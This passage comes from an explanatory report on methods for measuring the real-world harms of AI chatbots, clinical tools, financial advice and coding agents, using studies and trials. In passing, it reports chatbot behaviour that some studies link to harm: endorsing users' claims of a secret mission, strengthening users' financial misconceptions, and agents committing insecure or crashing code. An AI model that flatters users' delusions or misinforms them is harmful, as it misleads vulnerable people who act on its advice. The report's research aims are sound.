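Chatbots also create small natural experiments. A model chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse one person's request and answer a nearly identical one from someone else. To estimate whether refusals drive users away, *RAW* matched similar opening messages sent to the same model and compared how often people wrote again after a refusal and after an answer. Of the 13 combinations of model and dataset with enough data, seven showed a clear drop of 3 to 17 percentage points after refusals, and the other six showed no clear effect.

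The comparison fails if the matching misses something in the message that affects both the reply and the user's persistence. For example, a person determined to get around a model's rules may word the request in a way that makes a refusal more likely, and then keep trying. The study therefore calculates how much a hidden factor would have to change the odds of refusal to overturn each result.

This design could work well for chest pain. Researchers could find people who described almost the same pain to the same model version, which happened to advise some to rest and others to go to hospital, and then link both groups to hospital records. The company wouldn't have to give anyone bad advice deliberately. The method is best suited to the first reply, though, because the conversations diverge after that.

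### Comparing people with themselves

Researchers can also compare each person's weeks of heavy AI use with their other weeks, so that stable traits can't distort the result.

Suppose 300 people each had one emergency visit for a panic attack during a 50-week study. Each had five weeks that followed a long night-time conversation with a chatbot, and 45 that didn't. If 60 visits fell in the first kind of week and 240 in the second, the ratio of the weekly rates is:

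(60 ÷ 5) ÷ (240 ÷ 45) = 12 ÷ 5.33 = 2.25

Panic attacks were more than twice as common after the long conversations. But the end of a relationship could have both kept someone up all night talking to the AI and caused the panic attack. Symptoms can also prompt people to ask the AI questions, just as the patients in Pennsylvania looked up their symptoms before an emergency visit. Researchers should therefore also look at the weeks before each conversation. If visits were already rising then, the conversation can't have started the rise.

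The method works best for outcomes that come on quickly and can happen more than once. It is hard to use for deaths, because someone who dies has no later weeks to compare.

### Adjusted comparisons and negative controls

If none of these designs is possible, researchers can compare users with non-users and adjust for the differences they know about. In the example of the harmless chatbot, adjusting for perfect records of symptoms would remove the false effect, because users and non-users with symptoms both have a 5% risk. If doctors had recorded symptoms for only half the people who had them, adjusting would reduce the false ratio from about 5 to about 1.7, which a reader could easily mistake for a real 70% increase in risk. More data may not be enough, since adjusting for even 5,000 characteristics per person did not remove the bias from Facebook's advertising estimates.

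A *negative control* can reveal bias that remains after adjustment. One kind is an outcome that the AI couldn't plausibly cause but that the same bias would affect. For example, a chatbot's advice about chest pain shouldn't affect how many people get ear infections. If its users have 1.5 times as many recorded ear infections as non-users after adjustment, they probably visit doctors more readily, and the estimate of the chatbot's effect on heart problems is likely to be too high as well.

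Another kind of negative control reverses the order of events. Chatbot use in June can't have caused a hospital visit in March. If June use is as strongly associated with March visits as January use is, something other than the chatbot probably explains both associations. Finding no association in a negative control makes the main result more credible, but the control may have missed a bias that affects only the outcome of interest.

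### How many people a rare harm requires

The chest-pain trial described earlier would need about 196,000 people in each group, and rarer harms can require far more. If *p₁* is the risk without the AI and *p₂* the risk with it, the number of people needed in each group is approximately:

*n* = 7.85 × [*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)] ÷ (*p₂* − *p₁*)²

Using 7.85 in the formula gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, a difference half as large requires about four times as many people.

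Suppose researchers want to test whether using a chatbot raises the suicide rate by 10% from 14 deaths per 100,000 people a year, roughly the US rate. That increase would be 1.4 deaths per 100,000. If they offer the chatbot to one group but not another, and only 17% of the first group and nobody in the second use it, the difference between the groups shrinks to about 0.24 deaths per 100,000.

| Yearly rate without the AI, per 100,000 | Increase among users | Share of the offered group who use it | People needed in each group |
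|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 10% | 100% | About 12 million |
| 14 | 10% | 17% | About 400 million |
| 14 | 100% | 100% | About 168,000 |
| 1,400 | 10% | 100% | About 116,000 |

If 17% of people used the AI, the two groups together would need about 800 million people, more than twice the population of the US. Yet a 10% rise among 100 million users would mean about 1,400 extra deaths a year.

The last two rows of the table suggest that trials are more practical when they test for large effects or enroll people at much higher risk. A trial can also measure something more common than death, such as emergency visits for self-harm, though the effect on visits may not equal the effect on deaths. To detect small effects on deaths in the general population, researchers will probably have to rely on natural experiments and linked records. These can cover far more people than a trial can recruit, but they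 are more prone to bias.

### The ethics of randomising a possible harm

Researchers who already believe something is harmful shouldn't randomly expose people to it. *RAW* points out, for example, that a company testing a refusal policy directly would have to answer some of the dangerous requests it would normally refuse. Randomisation is easier to justify when nobody knows which version is better and participants have agreed to take part.

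Phang and colleagues argue that platform users should give informed consent to any experiment on their emotional wellbeing. This is partly why they recruited volunteers for their trial instead of experimenting on ordinary accounts. But volunteers may differ from other users, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that people who know researchers are logging their conversations may use a chatbot differently.

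A trial that gives half of users a model update a month later requires users' consent, especially if researchers want to link each account to medical records. A company could object that the delay adds no new risk, because it already changes its models for millions of people without running a trial. The objection is partly right, since releasing an update to everyone at once exposes more people and researchers learn less from it.

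Researchers can also reduce the risks of a trial. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) ran a pilot with 119 people before the five-day trial of personalised relationship advice in *Tailored to you*. In the pilot, the model sometimes made conversations more emotional, so they changed its instructions for every group. After the main trial, they explained its purpose to participants and offered to delete their data.

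Testing a safeguard avoids much of the ethical problem. A company could give half of the volunteers its current chatbot and the other half a version that suggests a break during very long conversations and doesn't endorse users' claims of a secret mission. Nobody would receive a version the company thought worse than the existing one. Fewer psychiatric crises in the second group would be evidence that the chatbot's original behaviour had been contributing to them. The company could use the result to decide whether to adopt the change, though the trial wouldn't measure the chatbot's total harm.

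Safeguards can also cause harm. Someone who leaves the conversation after a refusal might call a friend or might be alone, so a trial of safeguards needs linked outcomes too. It also needs an independent committee that can see those outcomes early and stop the trial if either group is clearly doing worse.

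## Advice that people act on: health and financial decisions

Most studies of AI advice don't track what happens after the conversation. A hospital in China could do so because it ran its own chatbot, randomly chose who could use it, and recorded what each patient's doctor did next. *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting trial, which covered more than 10,000 visits.

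### A chatbot before the appointment

The trial ran for a month from June 2, 2025 at a large public hospital in Sichuan Province. Most of the hospital's patients come from rural areas and have little experience with digital technology, so probably few people in the comparison group were using another chatbot. Patients book appointments with specialists without seeing a family doctor first, and a consultation lasts about nine minutes.

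The researchers randomly assigned 117 of the 179 doctors to an "exposed" group and the other 62 to an "unexposed" group. Whenever a patient booked online with an exposed doctor, the booking system decided at random whether to send the patient a link to the chatbot, on average about a day before the visit. Patients of unexposed doctors never received a link.

Patients with and without the link saw the same doctors, so differences between doctors couldn't explain differences in their care. But a doctor who had seen several well-prepared patients might have started to treat everyone differently, which would have hidden part of the effect. Unexposed doctors' patients received much the same care as exposed doctors' patients who had no link, so there was no sign of this spillover.

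The analysis compared 5,828 visits by patients who had received the link with 5,838 by patients who hadn't. About 6.6% of patients missed their appointments and so left no medical record. The analysis would therefore have missed anyone the chatbot had reassured into staying at home, but attendance was similar in all the groups.

The conversations and the medical records shared the hospital's patient identifiers, so they could be linked. The linked data showed that patients had used the chatbot before 998 of the 5,828 visits (17.1%).

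### Cautious about medicines, keen on tests

Two thirds of patients' messages described symptoms and asked for a diagnosis or cause. The chatbot, rather than the patient, usually brought up treatment. Patients mentioned general medicines in 11% of exchanges, and the chatbot did so in 59%. For diagnostic tests, the figures were 9% and 58%.

Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o to label whether each reply recommended a test or treatment and whether it added a warning. When the chatbot mentioned tests, it recommended them without any warning 94.5% of the time, compared with 7.8% for antibiotics and 3.8% for traditional Chinese medicine, which public hospitals in China prescribe widely.

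The researchers attribute this pattern largely to AI developers' concern about legal liability. Recommending the wrong drug could get a developer sued, whereas an unnecessary scan costs the developer nothing. The researchers sent the patients' opening messages to six widely used models and found the same pattern in all of them. Each model recommended tests without a warning in at least 92% of mentions, compared with 10% to 56% for medicines.

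That range suggests that developers' choices affect how cautious a model is about medicines. But it doesn't reveal their motives, because a careful doctor who couldn't examine the patient might also suggest a test before a drug.

### What the doctors did

Doctors' decisions moved in the same direction as the advice. The effect of the offer in the table is the intention-to-treat effect, so it includes patients who ignored the link.

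| What happened at or after the visit | Average rate | Effect of the offer, in points | Estimated effect on users, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any prescription | 87% | −4.6 | −27 |
| Traditional Chinese medicine | 18% | −2.2 | −13 |
| Antibiotics | 13% | −1.5 | −9 |
| Any diagnostic test | 23% | +2.7 | +16 |
| Return to the hospital within two weeks | 16% | −1.2 | −7 |

The result for return visits is marginally significant, but not after accounting for similarities among visits to the same doctor. The other results in the table are statistically significant. Average spending per visit barely changed, because patients spent less on medicines and somewhat more on tests.

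The effects were much larger among doctors who said they found it "very helpful" when patients had learned about medicine elsewhere. The offer reduced prescribing by about 10 points among these doctors and 3.5 points among the others. It raised testing by about 9 points among these doctors and less than 1 point among the others. This fits the idea that patients told their doctors what the chatbot had advised. Of the users who replied to a survey, 81% said they had told their doctor about the chatbot.

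### From the effect of an offer to the effect on users

If the link made no difference to the 83% of patients who ignored it, the whole change must have come from the 17% who used the chatbot. The calculation is then the same as for the symptom checker in the earlier example:

effect on users = effect of the offer ÷ share who used it = 4.6 ÷ 0.17 ≈ 27 percentage points

If doctors would otherwise have prescribed something at 87% of users' visits, the chatbot lowered that to about 60%. The division also widens the 95% confidence interval, which is about 3.4 to 5.8 points for the effect of the offer and about 19 to 34 points for the effect on users.

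Directly comparing the 998 visits that followed a chat with the other visits would have attributed to the chatbot some differences it didn't cause. First-time visitors were more likely to use the chatbot, and doctors give them fewer prescriptions and more tests whether or not they use it.

An effect of 27 points is surprisingly large for such short conversations. The researchers analysed 1,192 exchanges from 956 visits, so at least three quarters of the conversations consisted of one message and one reply. One possible explanation is that the offer also affected people who didn't use the chatbot. The hospital sent a separate message encouraging patients to try it, and some may have asked another AI instead. If this message alone had lowered prescribing by 1 point across the whole group, the effect on users would be (4.6 − 1) ÷ 0.17, or about 21 points.

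Doctors' estimates of their patients' AI use are evidence against a large rise in the use of other AI tools, but the evidence is weak because the doctors were guessing. They had not been told about the experiment. Exposed doctors guessed that 25% of their patients had used AI before the visit, and unexposed doctors guessed 16%. This 9-point gap is close to the 8.5 points expected if half of the exposed doctors' patients received the link and 17% of those used it.

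Patients who opened the link tended to be younger and were more often male and employed, so the estimate for users may not apply to patients who ignored it, such as an elderly farmer. The effect of offering the link is more useful to a hospital deciding whether to send it to everyone.

### Why the researchers don't call the result good or bad

Chen and colleagues decline to judge whether patients were better off overall. Doctors in China often overprescribe, so a fall in prescriptions could be an improvement, but the hospital's records don't show which patients went without a prescription they needed.

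Offering the chatbot reduced the number of visits with an antibiotic prescription by about 150 per 10,000. If 135 of those 150 patients had viral infections, which antibiotics don't treat, and 15 had bacterial pneumonia, the chatbot would have spared most of them a useless drug and put a few in danger. If the numbers were reversed, it would have done serious harm, yet the trial would have reported the same fall of 1.5 percentage points. The extra tests are just as hard to judge, since some may have caught a disease early and others may have wasted patients' money.

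The possible fall in return visits is also inconclusive, since patients may have stayed away because they recovered, felt less need for a follow-up or went to another hospital. In a survey that only 13% of patients answered, those with the link were less likely to say they would fully follow the doctor's advice (84.5%, compared with about 90%). However, the hospital's records showed no difference in how many patients bought their medicines or completed their tests.

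Some of the effect may have lasted. Between October and December 2025, long after the links had expired, patients who had received a link were still 1.6 points more likely to have a test at a visit, though this result was only marginally significant. The difference in prescribing had disappeared.

Independent doctors could have reviewed a sample of the records and judged whether each decision suited the patient. Researchers in Kenya did this for a tool that advises clinicians instead of patients.

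### A tool that checks clinicians' work in Nairobi

Penda Health runs clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who train for three years, complete an internship and treat a wide range of illnesses. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to check the patient's record as the clinician fills it in. A green mark means the model found no problem, a yellow mark comes with advice, and a red alert stays on the screen until the clinician acknowledges it.

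*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied 39,849 visits after Penda gave an AI decision-support tool to a random half of its clinicians. OpenAI funded the study, and OpenAI staff took part in the analysis.

The tool also ran silently for the other half, recording the alerts it would have shown. Like the ghost ads described earlier, these hidden alerts identified the comparison visits that the tool could have affected. The researchers also used the alerts to measure whether clinicians acted on the advice, by calculating the share of visits in which the last alert was still red. In the first weeks this share was 35% to 40% in both groups, so seeing the alerts made little difference. After Penda began coaching its staff, it fell to 20% among clinicians who could see the alerts and stayed at about 40% among the others. An evaluation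 that stopped after the first month would have measured the tool's effect while many clinicians were ignoring it.

A panel of 108 doctors then rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it. But the raters agreed only modestly about what counted as an error. They also saw only the written notes, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer ones, so some of the improvement may have been in the notes rather than the care.

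Penda called patients eight days after their visit, but only 39% responded. Among those who responded, 3.8% of the AI group and 4.3% of the other group said they weren't feeling better, a difference that chance could easily explain.

The calls also showed a problem with using patients' behaviour as an outcome. Among patients who had received inappropriate medicines, 7.9% sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate ones. Korom and colleagues suggest that people who got the medicines they wanted felt less need to seek more care. A clinic could therefore reduce how many patients go elsewhere by prescribing inappropriate medicines, which is another reason to interpret the return visits in the Chinese trial carefully.

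### Two deaths and what the alerts recorded

Penda's staff filed 12 safety reports during the study, and reviewers compared each one with the log. In one case, a young adult with chest pain and a rapid heartbeat died after seeing a clinician who didn't have the tool. Only the hidden log showed that the tool had generated several red alerts recommending a closer examination of the heart and lungs.

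In the group with the tool, a baby with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died. The tool had produced red alerts recommending oxygen, but this happened early in the rollout, when alerts didn't appear reliably and the system didn't yet record whether clinicians had acknowledged them. The reviewers therefore couldn't tell whether the clinician had ignored the alerts or never seen them, which a record of acknowledgements could have shown.

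The reviewers found no case in which the tool's advice created a new danger. But such reports cover only harms that someone noticed, so a slightly worse choice of drug that delayed a patient's recovery would probably have gone unreported.

### A second trial with better follow-up

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested the tool again between April and July 2025, with 9,691 patients and 103 clinical officers (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical help but had no role in the study.

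The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included persistent 
symptoms that brought the patient back, a need for emergency care, a missed diagnosis and death. Research assistants called patients on days 3 and 14 and kept trying those who didn't answer. They lost contact with only about 1% of patients, though with twice as many in the AI group as in the other group. An expert panel judged each possible failure without knowing which group the patient was in.

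Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. But after adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. The result probably reversed because the two groups were spread differently across clinics. One clinic, Zimmerman, saw 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% of the others. If patients there were more likely to have complications, the raw comparison would have made the tool look worse than it was.

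The adjusted result is still compatible with no effect, since its confidence interval runs from 45% lower odds to 8% higher. In absolute terms, the plausible range is from 13 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients to 1 more, so a large effect on failures within two weeks is unlikely.

Clinicians with the tool again wrote better notes, and experts approved of their diagnoses and treatment plans more often. Patients didn't clearly benefit, perhaps because about 98% of them avoided treatment failure anyway. Likewise, a tool that increased errors by 16% might leave most patients' two-week outcomes unchanged, so measuring error rates is a poor substitute for following patients when assessing harm.

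The experts also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 42 to be at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts thought the clinicians' response was justified in only 284 of the 1,000 cases. In this setting, good advice that clinicians didn't fully follow was a more common problem than bad advice.

Fourteen patients in the AI group and 17 in the other group died or were hospitalized, and the investigators attributed none of these events to the tool. Agweyu and colleagues warn that this doesn't establish that the tool is safe. They estimate that detecting a modest difference in such rare events would take more than 100,000 patients.

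An average can also hide individual cases. WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes how Njeri, a clinical officer, heard a sign of a heart defect in an infant through a stethoscope. She credits the AI tool with prompting the discovery, and a specialist confirmed the diagnosis and started treatment. "That's something I would have missed on any other day," Njeri says, though this is her own estimate of what would have happened without the tool.

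There is much less evidence about harm from chatbots that patients use on their own. Reiter, in *Real-world safety and harms from patient-facing LLMs*, found that most trials use healthy people acting as patients. In one exception, 100 real patients used a Google system before an appointment while doctors watched. The doctors never had to stop a session, but in three cases they gave safety information or corrections afterwards. With only 100 patients, the trial could still have missed a problem serious enough to stop 3% of sessions.

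### How many people follow a chatbot's advice

Advice can do little harm if people ignore it. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025) reports a trial at the UK government's AI Security Institute that tested whether people follow a chatbot's advice. It had 2,302 participants, chosen to be representative of the UK population. Of those who talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships, 75% later reported following its advice. Compared with casual conversations, the advice had no significant long-term effect on wellbeing.

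The 75% is the share of people who reported following the advice, and it doesn't measure how many acted differently because of it. If 60 of 100 people would have taken the recommended step anyway, the advice changed the behavior of only 15, although 75 could truthfully say they had followed it.

The wellbeing result doesn't show that the advice was harmless either. An average score for general wellbeing could hide harm to a few people. It could also miss a specific kind of harm, such as when someone stops taking a blood pressure drug and notices no change for months.

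Other experiments found people harder to influence. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) describes a test in which participants decided how much of a possible £97 prize they would give to a malaria charity. They preferred the AI's advice to a person's, but neither changed the amount. Akbulut and colleagues cite another experiment in which few people adopted moral advice that an AI had justified badly.

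These results don't necessarily conflict, because people may already have firm views about charity, whereas someone with an unfamiliar rash often has no plan. An advantage of the charity experiment is that it recorded an actual decision about money rather than relying on participants' accounts of what they had done.

### Financial advice in a simulated lifetime

Around half of adults in the US and the UK report using AI models for financial guidance, according to surveys cited in *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026). The paper simulates how such people would fare over decades instead of waiting to observe the results.

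Researchers asked 1,000 US adults to describe their finances and write requests for advice on spending and investing. A computer model then generated simulated people who earned wages, lost jobs, changed employers and faced rising and falling markets. For each year of a simulated person's life, the researchers took a request from a respondent in a similar position, replaced the figures with the simulated person's and sent it to GPT-5.2. A second model converted the answer into amounts to save and invest, and the simulation moved to the next year.

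People who followed this advice would mostly do better by the standards of economic theory than the respondents were doing. Almost all would have more than $10,000 in savings by age 30 and would hold broad stock funds instead of betting on single companies or cryptocurrency. The advice also had faults. For example, people following it would cut their spending sharply after losing a job, even when they had enough savings to avoid it.

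Requests written by men led to about 5% more wealth at age 60 than requests written by women, partly because the model advised men to hold more stocks. To explain the gap in recommended stock funds, the researchers added a label such as "I am a man" to requests that didn't reveal the writer's sex. About two thirds of the gap came from differences in what men and women wrote, and one third came from the label alone. An AI company could run this test on its own logs without outcome records.

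The simulation measures what would happen if people followed the advice every year of their lives. Real users might follow only the parts they like, or ask once and never return. The simulation also leaves out advice on managing credit, so it can't show whether AI helps people manage their debts or makes those debts worse.

### Beliefs about money and real trades

*Breaking Bad Financial Habits* (Ross, So and Lo, 2026) studied real people and measured their beliefs, but not their financial outcomes. Participants talked with a chatbot about a financial misconception they held. When the researchers had instructed the chatbot to correct the misconception, agreement with it, on a scale from −100 to 100, fell by about 49 points more than in a group that did an unrelated task. In a separate experiment, the effect of a similar correction was still detectable 10 days later.

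When the chatbot had instructions only to discuss the belief, 27.6% of participants came to hold the misconception more firmly, compared with 10.8% of those who did the unrelated task. Average agreement hardly changed because other participants moved the opposite way. Ross and colleagues suggest that the model's inconsistency contributed. When they asked GPT-4o repeatedly whether it agreed with common misconceptions, its answers to some of them varied between agreement and disagreement.

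Someone may become more convinced that they can predict the market and still never place a trade, so a firmer belief doesn't necessarily lead to a financial loss. The studies of ChatGPT outages described earlier use data on real trades but not on the conversations that may have led to them. None of these studies links a person's conversation with an AI to that person's trades, savings or debts.

A bank or broker with an assistant in its app could make that link by copying the Chinese hospital's design. It could offer the assistant to a random half of its customers, keep the conversations and match them to trades by account number. Its records would also have gaps, because they might not show money held elsewhere. If a customer put everything in her brokerage account into one technology fund, the firm might not be able to tell whether that was most of her retirement savings or whether she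 had ten times as much in a pension.

### Why market luck hides bad advice

Even a complete set of account records would leave the effect of the advice hard to judge. Suppose a chatbot steers an investor into a fund that earns 2 percentage points a year less, on average, than the alternative. The gap between the two funds also varies from year to year, with a standard deviation of 15 points. If each year's gap is independent of the others, the investor has a good chance of coming out ahead anyway:

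| Years since the advice | Chance that the worse fund is ahead |
|---|---|
| 1 | 45% |
| 10 | 34% |
| 30 | 23% |

An analyst would need about 440 years of returns from these two funds to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

In medicine, researchers can reduce the effect of chance by studying more people, since one user's heart attack has little to do with another's. This works much less well for investments. If 10,000 users buy the same fund on the same day, they all get the same return, and the analyst learns little more than they would from one account. Randomising who gets the advice doesn't solve this, because a good year for technology shares would still lift one group's returns much more than the other's if the two groups hold different investments. The study would have to cover many funds and many years.

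A 30-year-old who follows bad advice about a pension may not discover the cost until retirement. By then the record of the conversation may no longer exist, and the person will have changed jobs and perhaps divorced and taken advice from other people, all of which also affect the final sum.

Researchers can avoid much of this by measuring the advice's immediate effects. Within weeks, account records can show whether people put more of their savings into a single investment, paid higher fees, borrowed to invest or ran down their emergency savings. Researchers could then run those holdings through a simulation like the one Choukhmane and colleagues built and calculate the losses across thousands of possible markets. They could use the results to judge the advice by the risk it created, regardless of how the market later performed.

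Debt is easier to study because it depends less on markets. If a chatbot tells someone to skip a credit card payment and invest the money, the late fee and the interest will appear on the next statement. A lender that offered its assistant to a random half of its borrowers could compare missed payments in the two groups within a few months.

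## Code that stays in use: tracing defects to AI assistants

Code that an AI assistant writes stays in a project's files until someone changes it. Most teams keep those files under version control software, usually Git, which records every saved change, who made it and when. Many teams also log the faults their users report. An investigator can therefore trace a fault back to the change that caused it, which makes code the easiest case for linking an AI's output to its consequences.

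### From a session to a faulty line

Suppose a coding agent writes the login check from the earlier example, which accepts expired passwords. Each step leaves a record.

| Date | What happens | Record |
|---|---|---|
| March 3 | A developer asks the agent for a login check | Session log with the request, the edits and perhaps the model version |
| March 3 | The developer saves the change | Commit with an author, a time and perhaps a label naming the agent |
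| March 5 | A colleague approves the pull request | Review with any comments |
| March 20 | The company ships version 2.4 | List of the commits in that release |
| June 11 | A customer logs in with an expired password and complains | Bug report with the version number |
| June 12 | Another developer corrects the faulty line | A second commit, which mentions the bug report |

To trace the fault, an engineer finds the line that the June commit corrected. The engineer then runs Git's *blame* command, which shows the commit that last changed each line of a file, on the version just before the correction. This identifies the March 3 commit as the source of the line. If the team kept the session log, the engineer can match it to that commit by file and time, then check which model wrote the line and what the developer had asked for. If the developer had told the agent to ignore expiry dates, the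 model was following instructions.

SWE-chat, described earlier, covers the first part of this chain, from session to commit. Most other studies start at the commit or the pull request, because outsiders can see public code but not the sessions that produced it. Without those sessions, researchers need another way to tell which code an AI wrote.

### How researchers identify AI-written code

Code is usually traced to an AI agent by a label on the commit. Some agents commit code from their own account, and others name themselves as co-author in the commit message. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched more than 180 million code repositories for such labels. They found 28,154 commits from Claude Code's own account. Searching commit messages as well raised the total to 850,157, so the account search alone found only 3.3% of them. Even the larger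 figure is a minimum, since some commits carry no label.

Many teams also "squash" a pull request, merging its commits into one, which can erase the label naming the agent. This seems to be why OpenAI's Codex had 814,522 pull requests in one public dataset but only 843 labelled commits in this search. Claude Code had the opposite pattern, with 5,137 pull requests and 850,157 labelled commits. Studies of labelled commits and studies of pull requests therefore largely cover different products. Both count unlabelled AI-written code as human-written, which makes the AI and human groups look more alike.

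A label also covers a whole commit, so lines the developer typed can be mistaken for the assistant's. Conversely, if a developer later renames a variable in an AI-written line, *blame* will list the developer's commit for that line, even if the fault was there before the rename.

Instruction files for agents, such as CLAUDE.md, are weaker evidence. They show that a project has prepared for or adopted an agent, but not that the agent wrote the lines in question (*Agents on the Patch Path*, 2026).

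Companies can use the AI assistants' own records, which don't depend on anyone adding a label. These records can show how many lines an assistant wrote for each developer in a month, but a monthly total doesn't show whether the assistant wrote a particular faulty line.

Without a label or a record, researchers can use a detector, which estimates from the code itself whether an AI wrote it. *From Tokens to Files* (2026) tested one on 19,445 files from projects created before 2022, when AI assistance was still rare. The detector wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of whole files as AI-written, but about 9% to 10% of code blocks and 17% of single lines. Tracing a fault depends on single lines, where the detector is least reliable.

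*An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (2026) used detectors to examine whether human-labelled bugs were associated with code that looks AI-generated. Such an association could also arise if some kinds of human-written code look AI-generated and contain more bugs.

### The standard method for finding where a bug began

Researchers automate the backward trace with a method called SZZ, after the initials of its three inventors. It takes a commit that fixed a bug, finds the lines that the fix changed or deleted, and uses *blame* to list the commits that last touched those lines. It then flags those commits as possible sources of the bug.

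To measure how often SZZ is right, researchers need cases where the bug-causing commit is known. Rosa, Pascarella and colleagues collected fixes in which the developers had named that commit (*Evaluating SZZ Implementations Through a Developer-informed Oracle*, 2021). Lyu, Shi and colleagues used similar cases from Linux (*AgentSZZ*, 2026). The basic SZZ method found 58% of the bug-causing commits, and only 45% of the commits it named were correct.

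Some of the commits wrongly identified as the source of a bug only tidied the code. Other bugs can't be traced this way. In about 17% of the Linux fixes, developers only added lines, so there was no old line to trace. In another 7%, the cause was in a different file from the fix. For example, one fix to a disk driver corrected a problem that had begun four years earlier in a shared library.

Fixes that only add lines matter for security because they can supply missing safeguards. SZZ could trace a wrong date comparison in the login check, since the fix would change the line the agent wrote. But if the agent had forgotten to check the date, the fix would only add a line, leaving SZZ with no changed line to trace. A study using SZZ could therefore miss many of the safeguards that an AI left out.

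Lyu and colleagues gave the task to an AI agent that could search the whole project history. This raised the share of correct suspects to 79% and the share of causes found to 71%, a large improvement that still leaves many errors.

Suppose AI writes 30% of a project's commits and causes 50% of its bugs. If 45% of the suspects are correct and the rest are random commits, the AI's measured share of the bugs will be:

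(0.45 × 50%) + (0.55 × 30%) = 39%

The AI would still look worse than average, but by much less than it should. The errors may not be random either. A large commit touches more lines, so it has more chances to be flagged as a possible source of a defect, and AI-written changes are often large.

Khosravani and Mockus used a simpler version that takes each bug fix by a human and looks at the previous commit to the same file. Claude Code had written that commit only a third as often as its share of the project's commits would predict. This is some evidence against the idea that AI causes more than its share of bugs. However, the measure includes only human fixes, so it misses any of Claude Code's mistakes that developers use it to repair. Those could be common, since about 55% of Claude Code's commits were bug fixes, judging by their messages.

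### Warnings in 302,579 AI-labelled commits

Researchers can scan code for likely problems without waiting for bug reports. For *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) collected 302,579 commits labelled as the work of GitHub Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini or Devin. The commits came from 6,299 public projects, each bookmarked ("starred") by at least 100 GitHub users. They ran automatic checkers on the code just before and just after each commit, and counted an issue as introduced if it appeared only afterwards, on a line the commit had changed.

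| Type of issue | Introduced | Share of issues | Commits affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code smells, such as an unused variable | 432,748 | 89.3% | 25,740 |
| Correctness issues, such as an undefined variable | 28,931 | 6.0% | 1,650 |
| Security issues, such as unsafe handling of file paths | 22,687 | 4.7% | 5,142 |

The total of 484,366 issues is less alarming than it sounds because it includes code smells, which make software harder to maintain but may never cause a failure. About 91% of the commits introduced no issues, and only about 0.5% introduced a correctness issue. The researchers checked a sample of the issues by hand and found that about 86% were real.

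Some defects broke the software. In a popular web-scraping tool, for instance, Devin added a call that used an undefined variable, so the program would crash whenever it reached that line. The maintainer took 42 days to fix it.

AI-labelled commits also fixed existing problems. They removed slightly more code smells than they added, but added about 1.5 times as many security issues as they removed.

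Of the issues the researchers could follow, 22.7% were still in the latest version of the code. The share was 21.3% for issues less than three months old and 22.8% for those more than nine months old. This suggests that developers tend to either remove an issue early or leave it in, although the older issues came from earlier tools and different projects. An issue also counted as gone if someone had deleted or rewritten the file for another reason.

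The study can't show whether AI writes worse code than people do, because it has no human comparison group. Liu and colleagues left one out because they couldn't be sure that unlabelled commits were free of AI. Automatic checkers also miss many faults where the code runs but does the wrong thing. For example, they would probably miss a login function that accepts expired passwords. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2026) covers 126 studies, in which such functional bugs were one of the two kinds reported most often.

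### A company that doubled its output

Researchers can compare a company's developers before and after they start using AI. In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software firm set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the firm's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Logs from Cursor and Claude Code showed when each developer began using AI and how much they used it.

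Pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Not all of the increase was due to AI. The researchers compared each developer's change with that of colleagues in the same months and estimate that AI use multiplied output by about 1.5, though developers chose when to start using it and how much.

To check whether quality fell, they counted *reverts*, changes that undo an earlier change. The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly across the company, and it didn't rise when a developer started using AI. In the two weeks after an AI-labelled pull request, developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature.

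Over the same period, the share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but they don't rule out slower or less visible damage.

### The same rate, twice the defects

The number of defects can grow even if the defect rate stays the same. Suppose a team makes 1,000 changes a month and 2% contain a defect, which gives 20 defective changes. If AI doubles the team's output and the rate stays at 2%, there will be 40. To keep the total at 20, the rate would have to fall to 1%.

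Something like this happened at the company. He and colleagues estimate that, at the level of AI use in April 2026, each developer's pull requests had increased by 80% and reverts by 40%, so reverts per pull request had fallen by about 22%.

The right number depends on who is asking.

| Who is asking | What they need to know | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer deciding whether to use the assistant | Defects per change | 2% | 2% |
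| The engineers who repair faults | New defects a month | 20 | 40 |
| Customers, if one defect in ten reaches them | Defects they meet a month | 2 | 4 |

An AI company comparing two model versions also needs the number of defects per code change on similar tasks. A manager might accept 40 defects in return for twice as many features, but the engineers on call at night have to deal with the extra defects whether or not those features are useful. A security agency cares most about the total number of exploitable defects and how many computers run the affected code.

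The choice of unit also affects the comparison. The median pull request at the company grew from 35 lines to 61, so a constant defect rate per pull request would mean fewer defects per line.

### Why a revert is a weak proxy for a defect

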